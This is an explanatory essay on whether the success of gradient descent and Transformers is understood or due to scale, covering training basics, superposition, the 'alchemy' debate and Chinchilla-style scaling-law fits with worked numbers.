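# Is the success of gradient descent and deep Transformers understood, or is it a product of scale alone?

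## The basics of neural networks, gradient descent and Transformers

Deep learning is a way of making computer programs from examples instead of hand-written rules. The program is a neural network, a large arithmetic formula with many adjustable numbers. A procedure called gradient descent repeatedly adjusts those numbers to reduce the formula's errors on the examples. The Transformer is a kind of neural network published in 2017 by researchers mostly at Google. ChatGPT, Claude and most other language models are now based on it.

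These systems work very well, but people disagree about why. Some think they work mainly because of their scale (how many adjustable numbers the network has, how much data it is trained on and how much computation the training uses) and that there is little more to explain. Others point to regularities in training, including scaling laws, which are formulas relating a network's error to its scale. They also point to structure that people can read in the trained network, and to parts of what it learns that a formula can produce directly. To follow the argument, readers need to know what such a network computes and how training changes it.

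### Networks, parameters and loss

A neural network takes in a list of numbers and gives out another list. In between, it alternates two operations. It multiplies the list by a matrix, which forms weighted sums of the entries, and then it applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. A small network with one such step in the middle is

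f(x) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

and a deep network repeats the pattern many times, each round being a layer. The nonlinear step looks trivial but the whole thing depends on it. Without it, W₂W₁ is just another matrix, and a hundred layers can compute nothing that one layer could not.

The entries of W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are the network's parameters, or weights. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), modern systems have hundreds of billions of parameters and are trained on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words).

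Training aims to reduce a single number called the loss. When the network predicts a quantity, the loss can be the squared difference between the prediction and the true value. A language model instead gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on each token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, and these losses are averaged over the text. The loss on a token is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half, 4.6 if the probability was one in a hundred, and zero if the probability was one.

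A low loss on the training data is little evidence that a model has learned anything beyond that data, since a lookup table of the examples would also have a low loss. Developers therefore also measure the loss on test data, which are examples kept out of training. Generalisation means low error on such examples.

### Gradient descent

The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one per parameter: how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases and the rest stay put. Gradient descent moves every parameter a little way against its slope, then computes the slopes afresh and repeats:

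θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, ∇L(θ) for the gradient, and η, the learning rate, for the size of the step.

A model with one parameter is enough to see it work. Let the prediction be wx, and let the training data be two points: x = 1 with y = 2, and x = 2 with y = 3. Half the sum of squared errors is

L(w) = ½[(w − 2)² + (2w − 3)²], with slope 5w − 8.

Suppose gradient descent starts at w = 0 with η = 0.1. The slope there is −8, so the first step moves w to 0.8, and the loss drops from 6.5 to 1.7. At 0.8 the slope is −4, so the second step moves w to 1.2, and the loss drops to 0.5. Every further step halves the remaining distance to 1.6, where the slope is zero and the loss is 0.1. The loss cannot go lower, because no straight line through the origin passes through both points. The learning rate matters even in this small example. With η = 0.4, w alternates between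 0 and 3.2 forever, and with any larger η it diverges.

Of course nobody needs descent for this problem. Set the slope to zero, solve 5w = 8, and the answer is w = 1.6 in one step. This is a closed form: an explicit formula that gives the answer from the data without step-by-step descent. The same trick works for least squares with any number of parameters, where

w = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy

with one row of X per training example, provided the inverse exists. The term also covers an eigendecomposition, which splits a matrix into independent directions and a stretching factor for each. In the toy problem even the path of descent has a closed form: after t steps, w = 1.6 × (1 − ½ᵗ). For a network with nonlinear layers, setting the slopes to zero gives a tangle of nonlinear equations with no known general formula, and so developers descend.

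Practical training adds three things to the bare update. Backpropagation applies the chain rule backwards from the loss through the layers. It computes the whole gradient in one backward pass, whereas the forward method needs a pass per parameter, but *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) explains that it needs memory to store intermediate results. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, which makes each step noisy but quick to compute. Adam, which Kingma and Ba introduced in *Adam* (2014), keeps running averages of each parameter's slope and of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. A parameter whose slope is steadily 8 and one whose slope is steadily 0.008 therefore move by about the same amount. *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) reports that Adam is still among the most common choices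 in deep learning.

### One token through a Transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer as a translation model, with one half that encodes the source sentence and another that produces the output. Many later language models keep only the second half. Given the text "Paris is in", such a model predicts the next token at the position of the last one, "in", so that is the token to trace through the model.

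The model first looks up each token in a table. Every token in the vocabulary (about 37,000 in the original English-German model) has its own row of numbers, called its embedding, which is 512 numbers long in that model. Training sets these numbers along with the model's other parameters. The model then adds to the embedding a second vector that encodes the token's position, because the attention formula does not account for word order.

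Next comes attention, the only step in which information passes between tokens. Three matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The model takes the dot product of the query of "in" with the key of every token so far, its own included, which gives one score per token. Say the scores are 2 for "Paris", 0 for "is" and 1 for "in". A function called softmax exponentiates the scores and divides by their total, so that they become positive weights that add up to one: here 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The output is the average of the three value vectors with those weights, so about two thirds of it comes from "Paris". For all tokens together the formula is

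Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of a key. The division by √d keeps the scores moderate. Dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and Vaswani's team suspected that large scores push softmax into a range where its slopes are nearly zero and learning stalls.

The matrices that produce queries, keys and values stay fixed after training, but the model computes the weights in the average anew for each text. The original Transformer ran eight of these calculations, called attention heads, in parallel in each attention layer. Each head had its own matrices and used vectors of length 64. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a head as moving information from one position to another, and shows that where the head takes information from is algebraically separate from what it moves.

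The feed-forward layer follows attention and is the small network described above, applied to each token's vector separately. In the original model, it widened the vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, applied ReLU, and narrowed it back to 512. Its two weight matrices together held about 2.1 million parameters.

Neither step replaces the vector it started from. Each adds its output to it, and the running total is the residual stream:

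final vector = embedding + sum of all attention outputs + sum of all feed-forward outputs

Every later layer can use what an early layer adds to the vectors, unless a layer in between subtracts it. A normalisation step also rescales the vectors along the way. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers, each with an attention step and a feed-forward step.

At the end, one more matrix turns the final vector at "in" into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If "France" gets 0.5 and the text continues with "France", the loss at this position is 0.69. During training, the model predicts the next token at every position at once, which works because the model blocks attention to later tokens. To write text, the model picks a token using the probabilities, appends it and runs again.

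Current models differ in their components but share the same additive structure, in which each layer adds its output to its input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists more efficient forms of attention, feed-forward layers with an extra multiplicative gate, and mixture-of-experts layers, in which each token passes through only a few of many feed-forward blocks.

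### Representations, features and superposition

A representation of an input is the vector that a network computes for it at some point in the calculation, such as the residual stream at the token "in" after the tenth layer. The vector's individual entries usually have no obvious meaning, so researchers look for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, often as directions in the space of these vectors. The classic example comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen", as if one direction stood for gender and another for royalty.

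If a direction φ represents "a French city is under discussion", then the dot product of φ with the representation measures how strongly that property is present, and adding a multiple of φ should push the model's output towards French cities. Barez and colleagues call something a feature only if it both predicts the concept and has a causal effect. They treat the idea that features are straight directions as a useful approximation with known counterexamples, since some features seem to need a curved surface or several dimensions. Researchers who trace how features and layers feed into one another call the resulting sub-networks circuits.

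A vector of 512 numbers can hold at most 512 features if each feature's direction must be at right angles to all the others. Superposition is the idea that networks store more features than that by letting the directions overlap.

For example, a plane can hold three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the stored vector's dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two negative values are interference, and ReLU sets them to zero, so two numbers have stored three features without error. But if the first two features are active together, both at strength 1, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and each active feature is read at half its true strength. The method therefore works well when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because two are then rarely active together.

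A plane leaves little room for this, since directions 120 degrees apart overlap a good deal. In spaces of many dimensions, the number of directions that can be almost at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the dimension, so interference can be slight.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tested whether such arrangements arise from training alone. They trained a small network to compress five features of unequal importance into two numbers and then reconstruct the features. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

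That is a clean result about a tiny network on synthetic data. In large language models, superposition is still a hypothesis. It is popular mainly because it would explain why a single neuron (one of the numbers that come out of a nonlinear step) so often responds to several unrelated things. But Barez and colleagues point out that neurons can behave this way even when there are enough dimensions for every feature to have its own.

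### Every equation in view

*Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022) gives essentially complete pseudocode in about 50 lines. Anyone who trains a network can record every weight, activation and gradient at every step, while biologists and economists can't observe the systems they study so completely. Simon and colleagues write that "nothing about the learning process is hidden" and attribute the difficulty of understanding it to complexity.

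Replacing the single parameter w in the toy problem with a product, ab, illustrates this. The model can make exactly the same predictions as before, and any pair whose product is 1.6 gives the lowest possible loss, which is still 0.1. But the slope for a is now b(5ab − 8) and the slope for b is a(5ab − 8), so each parameter's movement depends on the other. Starting from a = 1 and b = 1, descent with small steps ends with both near 1.26. Starting from a = 2 and b = 0.1, it ends near 2.13 and 0.75, and starting from a = b = 0, it never moves. Seeing how the result depends on the starting point requires working through the dynamics, not just looking at the formula for the loss.

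A model with two parameters can be worked out in a few lines of algebra, but nobody can do this directly for one with hundreds of billions of parameters and nonlinear layers. The update rule does not explain why gradient descent from a random start reaches a low loss instead of getting stuck, or why, among the many parameter settings that fit the training text, it finds one that also works on new text. Nobody can tell what a feed-forward layer does just by reading the 2.1 million numbers in it.

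## What it would mean for deep learning to be understood, or to be scale alone

People often say both that nobody understands deep learning and that it works only because the networks are so large. These are answers to different questions, and each includes several claims that can be true or false independently.

### Five questions about understanding

Someone who says that nobody understands deep learning may have any of these questions in mind:

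1. Why does gradient descent reach a low loss on the training data?
2. Why does the resulting network generalise?
3. Why does the loss fall along a predictable curve as scale increases?
4. What do the trained weights compute? An answer would give the steps by which a particular network gets from its input to its output.
5. Could a designer derive the system from principles, choosing the layers and the learning rate by calculation instead of trial and error?

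For a simple enough model, all five have answers. Take the one-parameter model wx again, and suppose the data come from a straight line through the origin plus random noise. Gradient descent reaches the lowest loss because the loss is a parabola with a single bottom, and small steps always lead towards it. The result generalises because the noise in many data points largely cancels out, leaving w close to the true slope. The extra error from getting the slope slightly wrong roughly halves whenever the number of data points doubles. The trained model only multiplies its input by w. A statistician who knew how the data arose could derive least squares from that knowledge without trying other methods.

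Answering one question about a large Transformer can leave the others open. Researchers could trace every step by which a model adds two numbers and still not know why gradient descent found that procedure rather than another. A formula could predict the loss of a model ten times larger and give no information about what that model's weights would compute. A proof that gradient descent always fits the training data would not explain why the model succeeds on new text.

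### Three claims about scale

"Scale alone" can mean that scale is necessary, so that no small network, however well designed, could do what large ones do. This is a modest claim, because other things may also be necessary.

"Scale alone" can also mean that more of the progress over some period came from adding parameters, data and computation than from better architectures and training methods. Measurement could in principle settle this, but only if the two contributions can be separated. If a new kind of layer helps large networks more than small ones, part of the gain comes from the layer and the scale together, and there is no uniquely right way to divide it.

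Finally, it can mean that scale suffices, whatever the architecture and training. Taken literally, this is false, since a network without nonlinear steps can compute only linear functions at any size. A narrower version is that, among architectures that train well, the choice makes little difference at equal scale. Computer vision provides some evidence for this. Simon and colleagues relate that researchers argued for years over whether Transformers beat convolutional networks (which apply the same small filter all over an image) at vision tasks. The two performed about equally well once researchers matched the computation, the amount of data and the training recipe. But since they had to match the recipe too, the result doesn't show that training methods are unimportant.

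None of these claims implies that the success is a mystery. A random poll of 100 people has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, a poll of 400 about 5, and a poll of 10,000 about 1. Nothing but size makes the larger polls better, and statisticians can prove why: individual errors partly cancel, so the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of people. Whether scale causes a gain and whether anyone can explain the gain are independent matters, and all four combinations occur:

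| | Researchers can explain the gain | Researchers cannot fully explain the gain |
|---|---|---|
| **The gain comes from scale** | A larger poll has a smaller margin of error | A larger language model has a lower loss |
| **The gain comes from design** | Backpropagation makes gradients cheap to compute, as counting the operations shows | Multiplicative gates in the feed-forward layers lower the loss of a model of the same size |

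Someone could therefore believe that scale alone caused deep learning's success and also expect scientists to work out exactly why it did. If they succeeded, larger language models would move to the left-hand column of the table.

### The argument for scale

The best-known argument that scale matters most comes from Rich Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay on 70 years of AI research. Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards. His argument runs roughly as follows:

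- Computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, so over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, researchers get massively more of it.
- Most researchers work as if the amount were fixed. The obvious way to improve a program is then to build in what people know about the problem.
- This helps in the short run, but the gains level off. The built-in knowledge also complicates the program and makes it harder to benefit from more computation.
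- Search and learning are general methods that keep improving as computation grows.
- In the long run, therefore, search and learning win.

Sutton supports this with four examples from the history of AI. In 1997, a program that relied on deep search and special hardware beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. Go followed the same course 20 years later, with programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, learned networks replaced hand-made detectors for edges and shapes.

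The histories are real, but Sutton chose them because the general method won, so they do not show how often hand-built ideas survived. At least one did, since Sutton says that modern vision networks keep convolution and certain invariances. His conclusion also applies only to methods that keep improving with more computation, and somebody has to find those. The essay is therefore evidence that scale is the largest cause of progress in the long run, but not that any architecture would work.

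It also explains little about why learning works. Sutton calls the contents of minds "irredeemably complex" and urges researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about them. If that holds for neural networks, it will be hard to work out what trained weights compute, but the process that produced the weights could still follow simple laws.

After OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern made a bolder argument in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. GPT-3 was 117 times larger than its predecessor, GPT-2, and used an architecture from 2018. Nobody had designed it to learn new tasks from a few examples in its input, yet it did, and its loss stayed on the curve set by smaller models. Gwern took this as support for the scaling hypothesis, which holds that intelligence is simple units and learning algorithms applied to varied experience on a large enough scale. If so, networks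 should keep becoming more intelligent as they grow and train on more data.

Gwern, one of the strongest advocates of scale, still looked for reasons why it works. In the essay, Gwern asks why developers need to train large models when small ones with the same performance provably exist, and calls such questions "heavily debated". Gwern suggests that a large network contains a great many sub-models, and that those that memorise learn fastest. But no sub-model can memorise every sum in a collection of text the size of the internet, so one that does arithmetic eventually predicts better and takes over. This was speculation in 2020.

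How much the scaling hypothesis explains depends on the version. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) separates a weak version, in which error falls as a power law in computation, from a strong one, in which new cognitive abilities unexpectedly emerge as error falls. Measurements could refute the weak version. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that the strong version is not falsifiable because it does not predict which abilities will appear or when. It is therefore compatible with almost any abilities that a larger model turns out to have, so it explains them poorly.

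### Alchemy and divine benevolence

The complaint that nobody understands the methods is older than GPT-3. In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a Google researcher, received an award at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and told the audience that machine learning had become alchemy (Synced, 2017). In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Benjamin Recht explained that by alchemy they meant a way of working that gets practical results, and that they did not intend the word as an insult. They objected to a growing gap between those results and the field's understanding of its techniques, and to experiments that consisted of "trying things until they work". They most wanted better experiments, of the controlled kind that physicists run, and cared less about new theorems.

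The addendum also contains a deflationary explanation of why gradient descent works. Practitioners adjust an architecture until gradient descent or Adam can train it, so the architectures that remain in use suit these methods. They often do badly with faster methods, which may fit the training data sooner but then make more errors on test data. On this account, gradient descent works because people have discarded the networks on which it failed, not because it has a special power to learn. That can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't explain why gradient descent can train any networks at all, but it does mean that researchers can't study the success of gradient descent separately from the choice of architecture.

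Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, answered at once in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, calling the charge insulting and wrong. He wrote that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the aeroplane before aerodynamics. He also thought the charge dangerous. Although neural networks worked well in practice, they had no guarantee of convergence, so the field had abandoned them for more than ten years in favour of methods with proofs. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else.

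This is a good argument against dropping a method just because nobody can prove it works, but Rahimi had not proposed that. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, he agreed that alchemical approaches speed up the field, and asked for simple experiments and theorems that would let newcomers learn what experts know by intuition. LeCun claimed that the absence of a theory was normal at this stage. They disagreed more about tone and priorities than about how much anyone understood. The alchemy label was still in use years later, when the machine ethicist Thomas Krendl Gilbert applied it to AI in general and LeCun again disagreed, according to VentureBeat's *Even OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever calls deep learning alchemy*.

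The gated feed-forward layer shows what the complaint is about. The ordinary layer computes σ(xW₁)W₂, where σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. The gated version, as *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024) sets it out, has a third matrix:

z = (σ(xW₁) ⊗ xW₂) W₃

The symbol ⊗ means multiplication entry by entry, so each number in σ(xW₁) scales the matching number in xW₂. Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's inventors, tried several such layers in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) and found they worked better. He offered no explanation for the improvement, attributing it to "divine benevolence".

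The gate's improvement does not come from scale. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) compared models that all had 223 million parameters and used the same number of operations. The plain Transformer ended with a loss of 1.865. Changing its nonlinear function to GeLU lowered the loss to 1.863, and adding a gate lowered it to 1.807, so the gate accounts for nearly all of the gain. A model in the same experiments with five times as many parameters, only some of which were used for each token, reached 1.775. The gate alone lowered the loss about two thirds as much as this larger model did.

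This is close to the controlled experiment that Rahimi and Recht asked for, and it shows which part helps but not why. By 2024, a gated layer called SwiGLU was the most widely used variant in recent large language models. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still described the reasons for its success as poorly understood, and looked for them in how the gate affects optimisation.

### The case that a theory is coming

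Simon and colleagues, fourteen researchers in all, made the opposing case in April 2026. They think that a scientific theory of deep learning is already emerging, and they call it learning mechanics. It would not follow individual weights. Its aim is to predict aggregate quantities such as the loss, much as the gas laws relate pressure, volume and temperature without tracking any molecule. They offer five lines of evidence, each with a counterpart in physics:

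- **Solvable cases.** Mathematicians can solve the training of some simplified networks exactly, as physicists can solve the hydrogen atom, and the solutions suggest what to look for in realistic networks.
- **Limits.** Networks become easier to analyse as their width goes to infinity. The ideal gas law also comes from a limit, of infinitely many particles, and still describes real gases well.
- **Empirical laws.** Measurement has revealed simple regularities, above all the scaling laws. Kepler and Boyle likewise found their laws before anyone could derive them.
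- **Hyperparameters.** These are the settings that developers choose before training, such as the learning rate. Theory describes how some of them should change with a network's width, so developers can tune a small model and reuse the settings in a large one. Engineers use the Reynolds number in a similar spirit, to tell whether the flow in a pipe will be turbulent without solving for the flow.
- **Universal behaviour.** Image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise, and different networks often develop similar representations. Physicists know many cases in which unlike systems behave alike and a simple explanation lies behind it. Simon and colleagues add that the apparent convergence of representations depends on how researchers measure similarity.

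They write that training and applying large models remains more alchemy than science. Developers still train networks with methods they found largely by trial and error, and theory "plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning". Nobody can reliably calculate the slope of a scaling law in advance, and it is unclear why Adam consistently beats plain stochastic gradient descent on large language models. They expect a mature theory to solve such problems within the next decade.

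So the title, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, is a forecast, and it relies heavily on the comparison with physics. Like Sutton's histories, the comparison draws on successes. Boyle's law led to a deeper theory, but a regularity can also go unexplained for a very long time. A more persuasive argument is that it is easy to measure networks and repeat experiments on them. Simon and colleagues make a similar argument in reply to people who point out that decades of work have produced no theory. They say the successful networks are recent and have given theorists many new phenomena to test their ideas on.

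### Would it be the right theory?

Critics of the forecast tend to accept that some theory will emerge, but they doubt that it will be useful or cover enough. They argue that most work in learning mechanics explains what experimenters had already found and has given the builders of language models little that they use. The rule for adjusting settings to width is the main exception. Imbue, the company where Simon works, claims in its summary of Simon and colleagues that developers now use this rule to train language models at production scale. Critics reply that experiments or a toy model could have led to the same rule. This objection weakens the rule as evidence that practice needs elaborate theory, but it doesn't make the theory wrong or the rule less useful.

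A further objection is that learning mechanics doesn't explain what a particular network computes. Even with a perfect version of it, we might not be able to tell what procedure a given model uses to answer a question. Simon and colleagues compare their project to physics, and leave the workings of individual networks to mechanistic interpretability, which they compare to biology. They leave a model's capabilities, personality and goals to a third field, a kind of psychology. This division of labour is reasonable, but it means that their theory could succeed completely and still leave one of the five questions about understanding unanswered.

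Some people think theorists are studying the wrong thing. They argue that sophisticated theories of learning have been so hard to connect to the largest models that what's missing must be a theory of data. They appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem, which rules out a learner that generalises on arbitrary data. For example, suppose there are four possible inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, and a learner has seen the labels of three. Two labellings fit what it has seen, and they disagree about the fourth input. If every labelling is equally likely, any guess about that input is right half the time. The learner can do better only on data where some labellings are more likely than others.

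But the same example supports the opposite side. Regular data don't help a learner that prefers the wrong labelling or has no preference. The learner's tendencies have to match the regularities in the data, which is why Simon and colleagues answer that the field needs both a theory of data and a theory of how networks learn from it.

It is also hard to get falsifiable predictions from a theory of data. Writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but it is unclear how anyone could work that out from first principles, given only a loss function for each task.

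## How much of the progress is due to scale

A language model's loss depends so regularly on its size and its training data that a short formula describes it well:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are constants that researchers fit to measured losses. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind proposed this form in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), after training more than 400 models.

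E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, "Paris is in" could continue with "France" or "the". A/N^a is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. Doubling N divides A/N^a by 2^a, however large the model already is.

The constants that Hoffmann's team published were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the losses of 240 of the models by reading the colours of the points in a published chart, and fitted the formula again:

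L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Here is what it gives for a small model and for two of DeepMind's large ones, Gopher and Chinchilla:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | E | A/N^a | B/D^b | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.817 | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.53 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.817 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

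The small model's loss of 2.53 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among about 12.6 equally likely tokens, and Chinchilla's loss of 1.97 to that of choosing among about 7.2. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, about two per parameter per token to make the prediction and four to compute the gradient. Training Chinchilla therefore took 4,900 times as much computation as training the small model, and this reduced the part of the loss above E from 0.71 to 0.16. With the best split between parameters and data, ten times the computation removes about a third of that excess, and halving the excess takes about 50 times the computation. The data has to grow along with the parameters, because a model trained on only 20 billion tokens would never get below a loss of 2.17, however large it was.

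The original constants were off because Hoffmann's fitting program averaged the errors instead of summing them, which made it stop too early, and because the paper rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28. The original constants imply that the best models have about 70 training tokens per parameter. The corrected ones imply about 20, which matches Hoffmann's two other methods and the ratio used for Chinchilla itself. Even the corrected constants are uncertain: the standard error of B is 1,293, more than half of B itself. The usual grid of starting points for finding the best constants is also entirely heuristic, according to *Ambiguous Fits* (2026). The formula summarizes the measurements well, but nobody derived it from how networks learn.

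### Kaplan and Chinchilla

Two years before Chinchilla, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), by a team mostly at OpenAI, reported similar power laws. Doubling the parameters lowered the loss by about 5 per cent when nothing else limited the model. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A wide Transformer with 6 layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of a narrower one with 48.

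Both teams asked how a developer with a fixed amount of computation should divide it between parameters and data. Kaplan's team concluded that a developer with ten times the computation should make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann's team concluded that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2. Developers had followed Kaplan's team, and GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters but only 300 billion training tokens. To test their own conclusion, Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla with about as much computation as Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters but did better on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, it scored 67.5 per cent, over 7 points more than Gopher.

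Hoffmann's team attributed its disagreement with Kaplan's team mainly to the learning rate, which developers usually lower gradually during training. Kaplan's team had used one schedule for every run, so a model examined partway through had not yet had its learning rate lowered and looked worse than a model whose training had been planned to end there. Later researchers found causes other than this gradual lowering. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), Porian and colleagues traced the gap to the compute used by the last layer, the length of the warm-up at the start of training, and optimiser settings that need to change with model size. Pearce and Song attributed much of the gap to Kaplan's decision to leave embeddings out of the parameter count.

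Counting the embedding parameters makes a huge difference to the size of small models. One of Kaplan's models had two layers and vectors of length 128, which comes to about 0.4 million parameters without the embeddings. The embedding table held another 6.4 million. In a 48-layer model with vectors of length 1,600, the table adds only about 5 per cent.

So a scaling law can fit closely over many orders of magnitude and still lead to bad recommendations for larger models. Chinchilla's recommendation has held up better, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* confirms it after perturbing the original analysis. But it covers only how to get the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute. Developers also pay to run their models, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they now often train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter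 because small models are cheaper to run.

### Does a better architecture change the slope?

A power law is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes. A better architecture might lower the line without changing its slope, which reduces the computation needed by the same proportion at every size, or it might make the line steeper, so that the reduction grows with the model. The difference matters for the claim that scale is enough whatever the architecture. If every architecture had the same slope, a developer could make up for a poor design by using a fixed multiple of the computation, but if the slopes differ, the multiple needed grows with the model.

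Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a leading architecture for language before the Transformer. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps what it has read in vectors of fixed length. Gundlach's team trained Transformers of up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of up to 20.5 million on the same web text, tuning the learning rate separately for each. They took the irreducible loss to be 1.9 and fitted a power law in the computation C to the rest:

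Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2/C^0.093

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7/C^0.067

The Transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as computation increases. To reach a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer, and to reach 4.4 it needed 29 times as much. On these fits, every tenfold increase in the Transformer's computation multiplies this ratio by about 2.4.

Improvements to the Transformer itself barely changed the slope. The exponent was 0.093 for the modern version and 0.089 for a "retro" version, which used an older nonlinear function in place of the gate and older normalisation, position encoding and learning rate schedule. Replacing Adam with stochastic gradient descent also made little difference to the slope, though it made training less stable.

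Other comparisons of architectures have had mixed results. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Droppo and Elibol, which found that Transformers scale more steeply than LSTMs on speech, and two studies that found little difference in slope between architectures. Tay and colleagues found that scaling coefficients vary significantly between architectures, according to *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025). Researchers often attribute the slope to structure in the data, but Simon and colleagues note that details of the architecture and the optimiser may affect it too.

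Scale alone doesn't seem to be enough for every architecture that trains, because the LSTM trains well but falls further behind the Transformer as model size increases. The size of the gap is less certain. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, and there is very little literature on scaling LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow it. For small changes within the Transformer family, though, the claim that design matters less than size is fairly well supported.

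### Dividing the credit

Researchers usually compare scale with other causes of progress by using the compute-equivalent gain. A new method that reaches the same loss as an old one with a third of the computation has a gain of 3×. In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated from hundreds of published language models that better algorithms brought a total gain of 22,000× between 2012 and 2023.

Gundlach's team tried to identify the inventions behind that number. They ran ablations, removing one component at a time from a small Transformer and measuring how much more computation it then needed. Most components reduced the computation needed by less than 2×. All the changes they tested, including the switch from LSTMs, together reduced it by 7.9×. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7×, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding rough published estimates for mixture-of-experts layers,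 better tokenisers and better data brings the total to about 76×, which is too small by a factor of 290.

Their explanation for most of the gap is the difference in slope. The ablations measured gains in tiny models, but the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the budget. They extended their lines to a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations, and got a total gain of 3,360×:

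| Change | Gain at the 2023 budget | Share of the total (in logarithms) |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers sized by Kaplan's rule | 352× | 72% |
| From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6× | 12% |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply.

The 3.7× gain comes from Hoffmann's original, rounded constants. For this budget, Kaplan's rule gives a model of about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens. The corrected constants give about 10 billion parameters and 210 billion tokens, and reduce the gain from switching rules to about 2.4×. That would attribute less of the progress to the new sizing rule and more to the Transformer, without changing the total.

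The total of 3,360× is also shaky because it relies on extrapolating about five orders of magnitude past the experiments. Anson Ho calls this extrapolation heroic in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Gundlach and colleagues found that if the gap between the two exponents were 25 per cent smaller or larger, with the curve still passing through the measured losses, the total would be anywhere from 485× to 35,860×. Their broad finding still holds, because the two changes whose benefit grows with scale account for most of the gain in every case.

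Suppose the 3,360× estimate for better methods is right anyway. That is three and a half orders of magnitude, while Ho's team found that raw computation grew by seven over roughly the same period. Scale then accounts for two thirds of the combined progress and better methods for one third. But most of that third is the Transformer's growing advantage, which needed both the invention and the enormous budgets. Crediting all the scale-dependent gains to scale raises its share to about 96 per cent. Scale is the larger cause either way, but the measurements don't favour one figure over the other.

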